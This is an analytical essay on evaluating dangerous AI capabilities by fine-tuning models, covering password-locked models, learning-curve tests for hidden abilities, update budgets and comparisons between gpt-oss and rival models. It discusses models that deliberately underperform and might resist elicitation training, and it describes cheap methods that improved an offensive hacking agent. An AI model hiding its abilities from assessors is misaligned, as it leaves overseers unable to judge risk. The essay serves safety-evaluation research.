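These results may overstate how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues trained each locked model to perform well on the same task they later unlocked, so good answers were probably easier to elicit than they would be from a model with a natural blind spot. Their locks were also simple password rules, while a real model's performance could depend on context in much more complicated ways.

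Greenblatt and colleagues checked one version of this worry with transformers of 18 million parameters, which had to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the password rule from the start of training, and others learned it through later fine-tuning. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but that was still not much. This is mildly reassuring about locks that form early. It doesn't show how easily fine-tuning would bring out a natural ability, and the researchers say their results are less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate ones.

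AISI's evidence is also narrow, because both of its underperforming models started from the same Llama model. A real model might also resist training meant to bring out an ability, which the locked models had no reason to do. So a jump in score after one or two demonstrations is good evidence of a hidden ability, but an unchanged score after a small update is much weaker evidence that no ability was hidden.

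### Telling the two apart

Assessors won't have a password for the models they test, but they can run control experiments. The shape of the learning curve (the score plotted against the number of training examples) is probably the most informative result.

Revealing a hidden ability takes few examples because each one mainly shows the model which of its existing abilities to use. In Donoway and colleagues' illustration, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which is meant. Teaching a new ability takes more examples because they have to cover the subject. If a skill has 50 separate parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover them all. Until then, the trained model will still encounter parts that its training examples didn't cover.

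Donoway and colleagues turn this into a quantity called excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise, in bits, of the right answer to training example *i*, measured just before the model trains on that example. It equals −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right answer. L is the average surprise on new examples once training has finished. The sum over all the training examples estimates how much generally useful information the model has absorbed from them.

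A model that guesses on four-option questions gives the right answer a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits. Suppose training lowers this to 0.5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 71%. If the drop comes after two examples, the EDL is 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3 bits. If the surprise stays at 2 bits for 200 examples and then drops, the EDL is 300 bits. The model ends up equally good in both cases, but in the second it had to absorb a hundred times as much information.

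Donoway and colleagues report that revealing an ability takes little information in total from the training examples, and each additional example contributes less than the one before. Teaching a new ability takes much more, and the average contribution per example can rise for a while. This pattern held for several families of small models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When they taught a model multiplication first, training on a later task that had looked like teaching now looked like revealing, and took roughly 10 to 100 times less information. Whether training reveals or teaches an ability therefore depends on which parts of the skill the model already has.

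Other experiments support this. In *Bits That Count*, the companion study, a few bits from a single example were in many cases enough to unlock a large share of a model's best performance. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied models learning the identifiers of terms in a medical catalogue. In each pass through the data early in training, the models learned 21.1% of the term-identifier pairs they had some latent knowledge of and 9.7% of the others. They stopped gaining on the familiar pairs by the tenth pass but kept learning unfamiliar ones until the twentieth.

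Limiting the number of trainable parameters may work as a similar check. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original models and fully fine-tuned ones. Because so few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, a large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability.

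The learning curve can still mislead. A model may gain quickly at first just because it learns the required answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL depends on the training procedure, and they have worked it out only for supervised fine-tuning. The tic-tac-toe result also calls for caution because one example contained the whole solution.

Training on unrelated data helps with that last problem. The assessor trains a second copy on material that can't teach the tested skill and then runs the same test. After training on one science question, Cedar gained 17 points on hacking exercises, though the question can't have taught it to hack. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a smaller gain of the same kind on two of the four tasks after training locked models on a few of the weak model's own poor answers. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence, because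 Oak, which underperformed only on hacking, didn't improve at hacking after training on other tasks.

It also helps to give the same update to a weaker model that lacks the ability. If the weaker model's score rises nearly as much, the training data are probably teaching most of the skill. If its score barely changes, the stronger model probably already had some of the ability, although it may just learn faster. Modest gains are hard to interpret, since AISI's harmless comparison model gained 10 points on reasoning questions after training on a single programming transcript.

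Testing the model on held-out tasks measures how far the improvement generalises, especially if the tasks need a part of the skill absent from the training examples. A model that has memorised one winning game should fail against an opponent who plays differently. If training on one branch of mathematics restores performance in all the others, the model probably already had those abilities. Teaching a new ability can also improve performance on new tasks, so this check works best together with the others.

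### Two models with the same scores

In another invented example, two assessors each test a different model on a different set of practice hacking programs. Both models score 12% with their weights frozen and 40% after training on 400 worked examples. Each assessor then runs the controls, including training a weaker model on the same 400 examples.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 12% | 12% |
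| After 4 examples | 13% | 35% |
| After 40 examples | 19% | 39% |
| After 400 examples | 40% | 40% |
| After 400 unrelated examples | 13% | 31% |
| Weaker model, before and after the 400 examples | 5%, then 30% | 5%, then 9% |
| Programs with a kind of flaw absent from the examples, before and after | 12%, then 16% | 12%, then 38% |

The training taught model A most of the ability it gained, rather than revealing it. Training on four examples or on unrelated data barely raised its score, while the examples used to train model A raised a weaker model's score by 25 points. Model A barely improved on the kinds of flaw that the examples left out. For customers of a closed model, 12% is a fair estimate, but somebody with the weights and 400 examples could reach 40%, and probably more with 4,000, because the score was still climbing steeply when the data ran out. If the weights will be public,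 the assessor should either train for longer or add a sizeable margin to the estimate.

Model B already had most of the skill. Four examples produced 23 of the 28 points gained, and unrelated examples, which can't have taught it to hack, produced 19. The assessor should treat the 12% result as too low, even for a closed release, and look for the prompt that brings the ability out. Until someone finds it, 40% is the safer figure. More examples of the same kind probably wouldn't add much, but a much larger training run could still teach model B things it doesn't know.

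Real results will usually be less clear-cut. One update can both reveal a hidden ability and teach a new one, as with Oak's extra 22 points, and then an assessor can at most estimate how much of the gain the controls account for.

### When the knowledge comes from outside

One could attribute model A's hacking ability to the 400 examples rather than to the model. To avoid this problem, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) exclude outside help altogether in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They argue that external information makes it unclear whether the risk comes from the model or from the source of the information. They connect this to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do, and to liability law, where a court may have to decide who caused a harm.

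Their attacker may therefore change the model and its software, but only with feedback from the model's own attempts. To train the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, Wei and colleagues let it try practice challenges, kept the attempts that a verifier marked as successful, and fine-tuned it on those. They used 54 challenges from a high-school competition for development and held out another 36 for testing. (What this bought for a given amount of computing power is a question about budgets.)

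The rule isolates what the model itself contributes, but it leaves out much of what attackers would do. People who can fine-tune a model can also download exploit write-ups, buy textbooks or copy answers from a stronger model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker who could collect data in a harmful field, and forbidding this would have made little sense. If the score is meant to estimate what people can do after release, the training run should include data they could realistically get.

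An assessor can test for both hidden and newly taught abilities by updating the model in two ways. One update uses only the model's own successful attempts, and the other adds the data available to the attacker in the threat model. If the model improves after training on its own attempts alone, it clearly contributes a great deal itself. If most of the gain depends on the added data, the next step is to train an already released model on the same data. If that model does as well, the new release adds little for people with that dataset, even if the new model's score is alarming. OpenAI couldn't quite conclude this about gpt-oss, because it trained its own model but not the rival open models.

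Even Wei and colleagues' rule doesn't perfectly separate revealing an ability from teaching one. The practice challenges and the verifier are written by people, and both contain information about what successful hacking looks like. But they contribute much less than a worked solution would.

Results are harder to interpret when a developer trains the model on data that hardly anyone else has, such as unpublished laboratory know-how commissioned for its own tests. A high score then partly reflects what the data taught the model, not what it could already do. As with expert grading, a well-funded group might pay for equivalent data and a novice couldn't, but a thief could take the dataset along with the weights. A developer that finds a large gain from private data therefore needs to guard the data too.

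## Choosing the update budget

An assessor's budget for weight updates includes data, computing power, expertise and time, so a developer that commissions private training data for its tests has already made a choice about budget. The fourth premise of the case for updating is that assessors can reproduce an attacker's updates within an acceptable budget. Assessors can make small updates with few resources, but deciding how large an update to make is much harder.

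### A score that rises with spending

Any updated score is a score at some budget. Let σ stand for a strategy, meaning a complete recipe for getting answers out of a model, including its prompts, tools, number of attempts and any weight updates. The best score over all strategies that cost at most B is then:

S(B) = max { score(σ) : cost(σ) ≤ B }

S(B) can't fall as B grows, because someone with more money can still use the cheaper recipe. Allowing weight updates can't lower S(B) either, because the strategies still include every one that leaves the weights frozen. An assessor observes only the best result among the strategies they tried, not S(B) itself. That result is usually lower than S(B), but it can be higher if the assessor tries many strategies and uses noisy scores on the test tasks themselves to pick the best.

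The curve of score against budget has no natural end point. With $1,000, an assessor can rewrite prompts and perhaps run a short training job. With $1 million, they can pay for specialists and a large dataset. With a few hundred million, they could train a new model, and the original weights would hardly matter. Somewhere in between, the score starts to depend more on the money than on the model, but the curve doesn't show where. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that "it remains an open question how much elicitation effort is appropriate". They consider putting in more effort than the attacker would, after adjusting for quality, but think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort.

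Tests with frozen weights show how much the budget matters. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports tests in which the institute varied the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that models could use on each task. On its set of narrow hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours with 50 million. If the score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound, and the same must hold for the score of a model with updated weights.

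### What $36 bought

Wei and colleagues tested a small update budget. They gave their attacker eight hours of computing on an H100 processor, which cost less than $36 at Amazon's rental prices. The attacker started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder in a ready-made hacking scaffold and could improve the agent in five ways, learning only from the model's own attempts.

Wei and colleagues distinguish adaptation-time compute, which is used to improve the agent before it attempts a target, from deployment-time compute, which is used on the target itself. Improvements made during adaptation can carry over to many targets.

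| Way of improving the agent | What changes | When the attacker pays | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Number of fresh attempts | Deployment | Up to 33 attempts per challenge in 8 hours, at 20 rounds each |
| More rounds | Length of one attempt | Deployment | No gain beyond 40 rounds, which took 2.53 hours |
| Prompt refinement | Instructions, which the model rewrites after each failure | Deployment | Up to 15 rounds of rewriting in 8 hours |
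| Self-training | Weights | Adaptation | 7.1 hours, including one test run |
| Workflow refinement | Scaffolding, which the model redesigns | Adaptation | About 2 hours per redesign, plus 1.33 for the final test |

The team developed the trained weights and the new workflows on 54 practice challenges and tested them on the 36 held-out ones. To score repeated attempts, they ran each challenge 12 times and counted the successes, *c*. The estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

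pass@*k* = 1 − C(12 − *c*, *k*) / C(12, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A challenge with three successes in 12 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@2 of 1 − 36/66, or about 45%. The team then averaged these scores over the challenges.

The original agent solved a test challenge 58% of the time in a single attempt. Within eight hours, an attacker could raise that rate to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Part of the gain comes from giving the attacker repeated attempts and the original agent only one, but an attacker with the model file on their own computer can keep trying.

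The best method within this budget was prompt refinement, in which the model's weights stay fixed while it reads its last failure and rewrites its own instructions. This weakens the case for updating, especially since Wei and colleagues chose a setting that favours self-improvement, with a perfect verifier and an attacker free to train. An assessor with $36 to spend on either updating weights or refining prompts should refine prompts.

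Self-training did work, even though the team had only 33 successful attempts to train on, which they split into 181 prompt-response pairs. After five passes through the data, the model beat the original on the test challenges at every number of attempts the team reported. After ten passes, it did better on a single attempt at the practice challenges, but its answers became less varied, and its chance of at least one success in many attempts fell on both sets. The same loss of variety lowered success in Barnes's GPU kernel experiments. More training can therefore lower a particular recipe's score, but S(B) doesn't fall, because the assessor can keep the five-pass version.

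Training did badly partly because it used most of the compute budget before testing began. Collecting the successes took 1.68 GPU-hours and fine-tuning took 4.30, about six of the eight hours available. The remainder left time for at most three attempts at each test challenge, while the frozen model had up to 15, each with better instructions than the last.

The ranking could reverse in two situations. The first is when a target doesn't allow repeated attempts. A login page may lock the account after a few failures, and a company under attack may tighten its defences. Wei and colleagues call these environments stateful. An attacker can't learn from failed attempts on the real target there, so they have to improve the agent beforehand. The second is when the attacker has many targets. One pass over the 36 test challenges took 1.12 GPU-hours, so one pass over 1,000 similar targets would take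 about 31, and six hours of preparation would add only a fifth to that. An attacker who means to try a thousand small companies once each therefore has a much better reason to train than one with a single program to break.

The evidence is limited in other ways too. The model is older, and the test has 36 school-level challenges, so each is worth almost three percentage points. The team also used a simple training method, and notes that attackers might use reinforcement learning instead.

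### Rules for setting the sum

One way to choose B is to match it to the resources of a specific type of attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, sorts attackers into five bands by money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and five by time, from under a day to over six months. It places large-scale malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, in the $1 million to $10 million band. Most violent groups have spent far less. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost under $50,000. But Wei and colleagues' $36 experiment and a single $500 run of per-task training both fall in the lowest band, so lack of money rarely rules out a small update.

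Lack of skill might prevent some attackers from updating a model's weights. The taxonomy describes two example attackers, a radicalised graduate student with less than $1,000 and a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million. Both fall below the skill level at which it assumes people can change the weights. An assessor who followed these profiles literally would keep the weights frozen when testing for either attacker, even though the criminal group could pay for at least 100 training runs at $500 each, or hire someone to carry them out.

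An assessor who matches an attacker's total budget also underestimates what the attacker can do, because the attacker can concentrate the money. A group with $50,000 and one target could spend all of it on that target. An assessor who spread $50,000 over 40 test tasks would have $1,250 for each, enough for two runs, and one who gave every task the attacker's full budget would spend $2 million. Some of an attacker's resources can't be bought. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model is unable to do serious cyber harm, points out that a state might hold a private database of software vulnerabilities, which would make better training data than the assessor has. It proposes setting the capability threshold conservatively to compensate.

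Despite these problems, naming an adversary forces the assessor to write down a budget before seeing any results. The taxonomy compares this to a pre-analysis plan in medicine, which makes it harder for researchers to adjust their methods until they get the result they want.

An assessor could instead match the kinds of updates that the release will let users make, as OpenAI does when it fine-tunes models whose weights it will publish. This helps the assessor choose which kinds of strategy to include, but not how much to spend on them. If users will update the model through a fine-tuning interface, the assessor can come close to working out a budget, because the developer sets the prices and can cap the size of a job. The approach gives no budget for open weights, where having one matters most.

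Wei and colleagues suggest a third approach, which is to increase the number of attempts and the length of runs until the score stops rising, and to show that it has. AISI is working on something similar, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". With this approach, evaluators don't have to guess how much money an attacker has, but it is hard to show that a score has stopped rising.

Part of the difficulty is how scores grow. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and every system kept improving. The paper measures performance in Elo, the rating scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Extending a single session does better than that for a while and then worse, so the long-run gain is at most logarithmic.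 A rough model of such a curve is:

S(B) = *a* + *b* · log₁₀ B

Here *b* is the number of points each tenfold increase in the budget adds. If *b* is 8, going from $100 to $1,000 adds 8 points, and the next 8 points cost another $9,000. The curve flattens when plotted against dollars but is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of dollars. So an assessor could report from the same data that the score had levelled off or that it was still climbing steadily.

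A curve may also look flat because of a turn limit or a timeout rather than the model itself, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains and found that longer runs usually improved performance at first, then stopped helping or made it worse. A single run wasn't enough to locate the plateau because an agent may take a different path each time.

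*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) raises a more serious problem for weight updates, because it studied AI agents that train other models. On a set of school mathematics problems, the agents made about 90% of their improvement in the first half of their token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On a much harder competition, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which is within the noise. The paper attributes this to the agents' habit of polishing their initial strategy. So the score had levelled off for one strategy, but S(B), which covers every strategy, could still have jumped if somebody had tried a different one.

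Plateaus also differ between models and tasks. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger token budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that more expensive runs didn't necessarily do better on a defensive exercise. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and that every model levelled off within its usual budget on a set of health questions. AISI suggests that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An assessor might therefore reach a plateau quickly and cheaply on written biology questions, but run out of money before reaching one on hacking tasks.

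The remaining rule is to set one standard budget for everyone. AISI did this when it estimated time horizons, capping each task at 2.5 million tokens, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the aim was to keep results comparable. Comparability is an advantage, but the cap became outdated as models improved. By 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in the set, even under the cap. When it re-estimated horizons at 50 million tokens, progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper. A standard budget for weight updates would become outdated in the same way. California lawmakers also considered a standard budget in SB 1047, which was vetoed. The bill would have covered models fine-tuned within a specified amount of computing power.

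Falling prices affect all of these rules because misuse happens after the test. Suppose the price of training halves every year. Two years after release, an attacker with $1,000 can buy training that cost $4,000 at the time of the test. On the logarithmic curve with *b* = 8, that adds 8 · log₁₀ 4, or about 5 points, which the assessor could add as a margin without paying for a $4,000 run. For a closed model, the developer can repeat the test when prices have fallen. Published weights can remain available indefinitely, so the margin depends on how many years the assessor wants it to cover.

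In practice the rules work best in combination. The form of release, together with the risk of theft, determines which kinds of update to include. The named adversary sets the highest budget worth testing, and the assessor reports scores at a few standard sums on the way up, so that others can compare them. They can stop early if the threshold is out of reach. A model that scores *g* points below the threshold at budget B would need roughly:

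B · 10^(*g*/*b*)

If the gap is 30 points, *b* is 8 and the assessor has spent $1,000, reaching the threshold would cost about $5.6 million, which rules out most of the attackers in the taxonomy. If the gap is 5 points, it would cost about $4,200. The estimate fails if somebody finds a better strategy, so it can be a reason to stop spending but doesn't prove that the model is safe.

### The cost of a whole suite

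Cybench has 40 hacking tasks. Training a model separately on each one, with three runs per task because results vary by chance, would take 120 runs. At $500 a run, as in the TTT-Discover experiments, this costs $60,000 for one model. The assessor also needs reference models, and testing two of them alongside the new model brings the total to $180,000. Giving a baseline with frozen weights the same number of attempts would add a good deal more.

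A single domain fine-tune can serve the whole suite. For *m* models, *r* repeats and *n* tasks, the two costs are:

per-task updates: *m* · *r* · *n* · *c*

shared fine-tune: D + *m* · *r* · (F + *n* · *e*)

Here *c* is the cost of one per-task run, D the cost of the training data, F the cost of one fine-tuning run and *e* the cost of running the trained model on one task. At Wei and colleagues' prices, collecting the successful attempts and fine-tuning cost about $27, and running the trained model once on all the test challenges cost about $5. Three repeats on three models would cost less than $300, because the practice challenges were free and the model generated its own training data.

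A serious domain fine-tune costs much more, mostly because of the data. If an assessor commissions 400 worked exercises at $200 each, the data costs $80,000. Keeping the total at $180,000 then leaves about $11,000 for each of the nine training and test runs, many times what Wei and colleagues spent. For most suites, the domain fine-tune seems the better purchase. The shared copy also resembles what an attacker could download, while a per-task update imitates someone who devotes a whole run to one target.

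The $500 figure is for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small model by 2026 standards, and comes to about $1.20 per million generated tokens, including training. The Tsinghua taxonomy lists the output price of Kimi K2.5, a much larger open model, as $3 per million tokens in April 2026. At that price, generating the same 410 million tokens would cost about $1,230 per run before any training, or roughly $150,000 for the 120 runs on one model. The cost of a run on a closed frontier model depends on the developer's hardware and what else the company would have used it for.

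An assessor can spend less by training only on tasks where it could change the result. If the frozen model already solves 25 of the 40 tasks, one training run on each of the other 15 costs $7,500. The assessor can then repeat runs only on tasks whose outcome affects the decision.

Spending on updates also competes with spending on more tests. In Bova and colleagues' model of dangerous-capability testing, with constant sensitivity *r*, the highest danger level that the tests detect falls short of the true level by about 1/*r* on average. In the earlier example, the frozen model is at level 6, the fine-tuned version is at level 8 and the threshold is 7. An assessor who spends everything on testing the frozen model might reach a sensitivity of 2 and estimate its level at about 5.5 on average, but those tests can't detect the crossing because the frozen model is below the threshold. If the assessor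 spends most of the money on fine-tuning, and can afford so few tests that the sensitivity drops to 0.5, the average estimate is about 6, but the tests have a 39% chance (1 − exp(−0.5)) of detecting the crossing.

### Time, access and security

Skilled labour usually slows an update more than computing time does. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on 16 GPUs, so 4.30 GPU-hours would have taken about a quarter of an hour. Assembling the data, getting the training to work and reading the transcripts take days or weeks, and the period before a release is short. For gpt-oss, OpenAI considered only outside recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. *Safety case template for frontier AI* warns that fine-tuning may not converge or may not carry over to new tasks. An assessor who is out of time can't easily tell whether the training was done badly or the model lacks the ability.

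The model may still be changing during those weeks. Shah and colleagues describe how developers leave a safety buffer by testing for signs that a model is some distance short of a threshold, so that they have time to prepare before the model reaches it. Assessors could similarly do the slow work of settling the data and training recipe on an early snapshot, then rerun the finished recipe on the version the developer means to release.

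Outside assessors face a harder obstacle, because most of them can't train a closed model. Whatever their budget, they can only measure how well the model does with frozen weights, so Premise 4 fails for them unless the developer helps. A developer could run the training to the outsider's specification while the outsider keeps the test tasks secret, but a company that hopes for a low score has little reason to train well. The Tsinghua taxonomy proposes that an independent body check whether developers' tests match the attackers they have described, and keep a public registry of the attacker profiles and results. If the registry also recorded the update budget in advance, outsiders could see whether the developer had used all of it, though they would still find it hard to judge how well.

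A successful update also leaves the assessor with a more dangerous model than the one the developer plans to release. Protection that suits the original may be too weak for the trained copy. LoRA stores all the changes in a small file that is easy to copy. The file is useless without the original weights, but if those are public, a thief needs only the file. The training method is sensitive too. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adopt their methods, and published them because they judged that better risk assessment outweighed the danger. An assessor can delete the trained copy after the tests, but then nobody else can check the score without paying for the training again.

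## Comparing updated scores with frozen baselines

An updated score that outsiders can't easily check still has to be compared with something, usually the frozen scores of other models. In the gpt-oss assessment, Wallace and colleagues didn't train the rival open models further because they lacked the capacity to do so for each one. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst an attacker could do with those models. As a partial substitute, they tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial tool that reportedly runs on a version of DeepSeek R1 adapted for browsing.

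### Training one model and not its rivals

An attacker who can train a model can also leave it alone, so a rival's best updated score, U, can't be lower than its frozen score, F. It follows that:

U(new) − U(rival) ≤ U(new) − F(rival)

If an assessor trains only the new model, its measured advantage will equal or exceed what it adds for an attacker who could train either model. This doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would add little to the biological help people could already get, and matched training would probably have strengthened that conclusion. Where o3 scored higher, its lead also holds, because OpenAI gave it no extra training for the comparison. Wallace and colleagues similarly expect most differences in set-up to have favoured their model, so they are more confident that any model that still beat it was more capable.

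The argument requires U(new) to be close to what a real attacker would reach. OpenAI's training data were patchy, and if better data would have helped gpt-oss much more than its rivals, its true advantage could be larger than measured.

Frozen baselines don't support some other conclusions. The trained gpt-oss scored slightly higher than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, but the same training might have put DeepSeek ahead. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss was ahead even before the training, but that ranking applies only to the models as released. The rivals' frozen scores also don't show how far existing open models would be from High if someone trained them. This matters because Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a High or Critical level without any clear jump. An assessor who looked only at the size of each step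 could approve all of them.

### Thresholds and expert baselines from frozen tests

A score threshold is useful only if somebody has linked the score to a real ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Under this standard, developers would state which scores "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before testing. In one illustration, a developer treats a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, as strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill.

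Fine-tuning can make a score a less reliable measure of ability, because it may teach a model the test's format and conventions along with its subject. The old 60% threshold is still useful when an updated model scores below it. That result is better evidence that the model lacks the skill than a frozen score below 60%, because the model fell short even after training. But an updated score above 60% is weaker evidence of danger than a frozen score above 60%.

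Some thresholds include a safety margin for later training, of the kind METR suggested. Suppose a developer thinks danger begins at a score of 60 and lowers the threshold to 50 to allow for fine-tuning after release. Comparing an updated score with 50 would allow for that fine-tuning twice.

Expert baselines have a similar problem. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI gave 12 PhD experts a set of 52 questions and set the baseline at the 80th percentile of their scores, which is roughly the third-best score. Sources can also label the same baseline differently. OpenAI's model card calls the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA a consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviews 115 human baselines and concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to robustly measure differences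 between models and people.

Training the model makes its conditions differ more from the experts'. The trained gpt-oss had been trained on protocols with planted errors, and OpenAI doesn't report giving the experts similar practice beforehand. The model still scored below them, so this difference doesn't change the verdict. If it had beaten them, the score alone wouldn't have shown whether it could now troubleshoot like an expert or had only learned to spot planted errors.

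### Trends, training recipes and test material

A change of method can also look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose three generations of a model score 20, 30 and 40 with frozen weights, but assessors start fine-tuning at the third generation, raising its score to 55. The published scores would be 20, 30 and 55, and the pace of progress would seem to more than double. AISI saw a similar effect with frozen weights, when a larger token limit made recent progress look steeper.

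Assessors can avoid a false jump in scores by continuing to test new models with frozen weights and also applying the new method to at least one older model. They need a broad set of tasks for this comparison, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

Equal spending doesn't guarantee equally good training. OpenAI uses its training software on its own models, so Kimi K2 might have gained less than gpt-oss from an identical run just because the settings didn't suit it. Training data can also suit one model better than another. Wallace and colleagues found that training gpt-oss on solutions from a precursor of o3 didn't help, even when gpt-oss first reworded every message to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

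*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that assessors always score answers in the same way, but decide how strictly to standardise prompts based on their goal. A prompt that doesn't suit a model shows little about what the model could do. The same reasoning applies to training, so assessors should fix the budget and let the recipe vary between models. The budget has to include the search for a recipe. A team that tries 30 settings on its own model and one on a rival has not treated them equally, even if the final runs use the same amount of compute.

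Overlap between training data and test tasks distorts the comparison because it helps only the trained model. OpenAI dropped the Cybench challenges that overlapped with its other hacking sets. The biology training data included the biology questions from GPQA, so a score on those questions would mean less for the trained model than for the frozen ones. The data also included a tacit-knowledge set that OpenAI created with Gryphon Scientific, which had helped build two of the four biology tests. The trained model could have learned a question style that was new to the frozen models, though nothing suggests that any questions were the same.

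Automatic graders can also distort the comparison. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that grading models favour answers from models in their own family, and a model trained against one grader might learn what that grader rewards. Assessors should therefore use a different grader for the final score than for training, or have people check a sample of the answers.

Updates can also raise the single-attempt score while lowering the many-attempt score, as Wei and colleagues found when longer self-training made a model's answers less varied. In an invented and deliberately extreme case, a frozen model has a 20% chance on each of ten tasks. After training, it has a 90% chance on four of them and no chance on the other six:

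| | One attempt per task | At least one success in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 20% | 93% |
| Updated | 36% | 40% |

The one-attempt column applies to an attacker with a single chance at a live network, and the 12-attempt column to one who can practise on a copy. If an assessor published only one column, the same update could look like a large gain or a large loss, depending on which column it was.

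### Two models and one threshold

In another invented example, model A scores 40 with frozen weights and 55 after an update. Model B scores 45 with frozen weights and 48 after an update with the same budget. The developer set its threshold of 50 using frozen scores.

| What the assessor compares | A | B | Leader | Above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both frozen | 40 | 45 | B by 5 | Neither |
| Only A updated | 55 | 45 | A by 10 | A |
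| Only B updated | 40 | 48 | B by 8 | Neither |
| Both updated | 55 | 48 | A by 7 | A |

If the developer will keep both models closed and protect the weights well, it should compare the frozen scores. B is more capable by that measure, and neither model reaches the threshold. If the developer will publish the weights, it should compare the updated scores. A is then the riskier model to release, although its frozen score is lower.

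The choice of scores also affects estimates of what a release adds. If B is already public and the developer wants to publish A, the frozen scores suggest that A adds nothing, but A leads by 7 points when both models are updated. Updating only A would exaggerate this lead to 10 points. If A is already public and B is the new model, updating only B makes B look 8 points ahead when it is 7 behind. The developer might then hold B back even though attackers already have access to A, which scores higher when both are updated.

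Whether A has crossed the threshold depends on what the developer's threshold of 50 represents. If danger begins at 50, however the model reached that score, A has crossed it and the developer shouldn't publish the weights without stronger safeguards. If danger begins at 60 and the developer set the threshold ten points lower to allow for later training, A's updated score of 55 should be compared with 60, and A is still 5 points short. The ten-point margin was a poor guess for both models, since A gained 15 points and B gained 3. A model with a frozen score of 48 would pass the test, but if it gained as much as A it would reach 63, past the danger level.

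If nobody recorded how the developer chose 50, assessors can try to recalibrate by giving the same update to an older model, C, which scored about 50 frozen. If C then scores 61, they could use 61 as the threshold for updated scores, which would put A below it. This is reasonable if C's weights have been public for some time, people have trained it freely, and the results have been tolerable. But if C was always closed, nobody outside the developer has ever had a model that scores 61. Assessors would then be treating that level of ability as safe only because C could have reached it.

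### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

All the scores in the example are uncertain. A second training run with the same data would give a slightly different model, and a different set of test tasks would give a different average. Roughly, the standard error (SE), which measures the typical size of the error due to chance, satisfies:

SE² = V(task)/*n* + V(run)/R + V(attempt)/(*n* · R · *k*)

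Here *n* is the number of tasks, R the number of training runs and *k* the number of attempts per task in each run. V(task) is the variance in difficulty between tasks, V(run) the variance between training runs, and V(attempt) the variance between attempts at the same task.

Suppose the standard deviations are 40 points between tasks, 4 between training runs and 30 between attempts, and an assessor trains once and makes five attempts at each of 40 tasks. The three variance terms are then 40, 16 and 4.5, so the standard error is about 7.8 points. An assessor who measured only the variation between attempts would report 2.1. Training three times, with five attempts per task each time, would lower the standard error to about 6.8, and only a larger set of tasks would lower it much further.

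Wallace and colleagues' intervals for the hacking tests cover only the variation between attempts, because they resampled the model's attempts at each challenge and recalculated the score. The intervals leave out variation from the choice of challenges and between training runs. They note that the method can produce skewed intervals. If a model solved a challenge once in 12 attempts, 12 random draws from those attempts miss the success about 35% of the time, but resampling can't add a success to a challenge the model never solved. They also say they used the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would normally give a 90% interval, but the graph's caption calls it 95%. Including the missing sources of variation would widen the intervals, making the small gain from hacking practice even harder to distinguish from zero.

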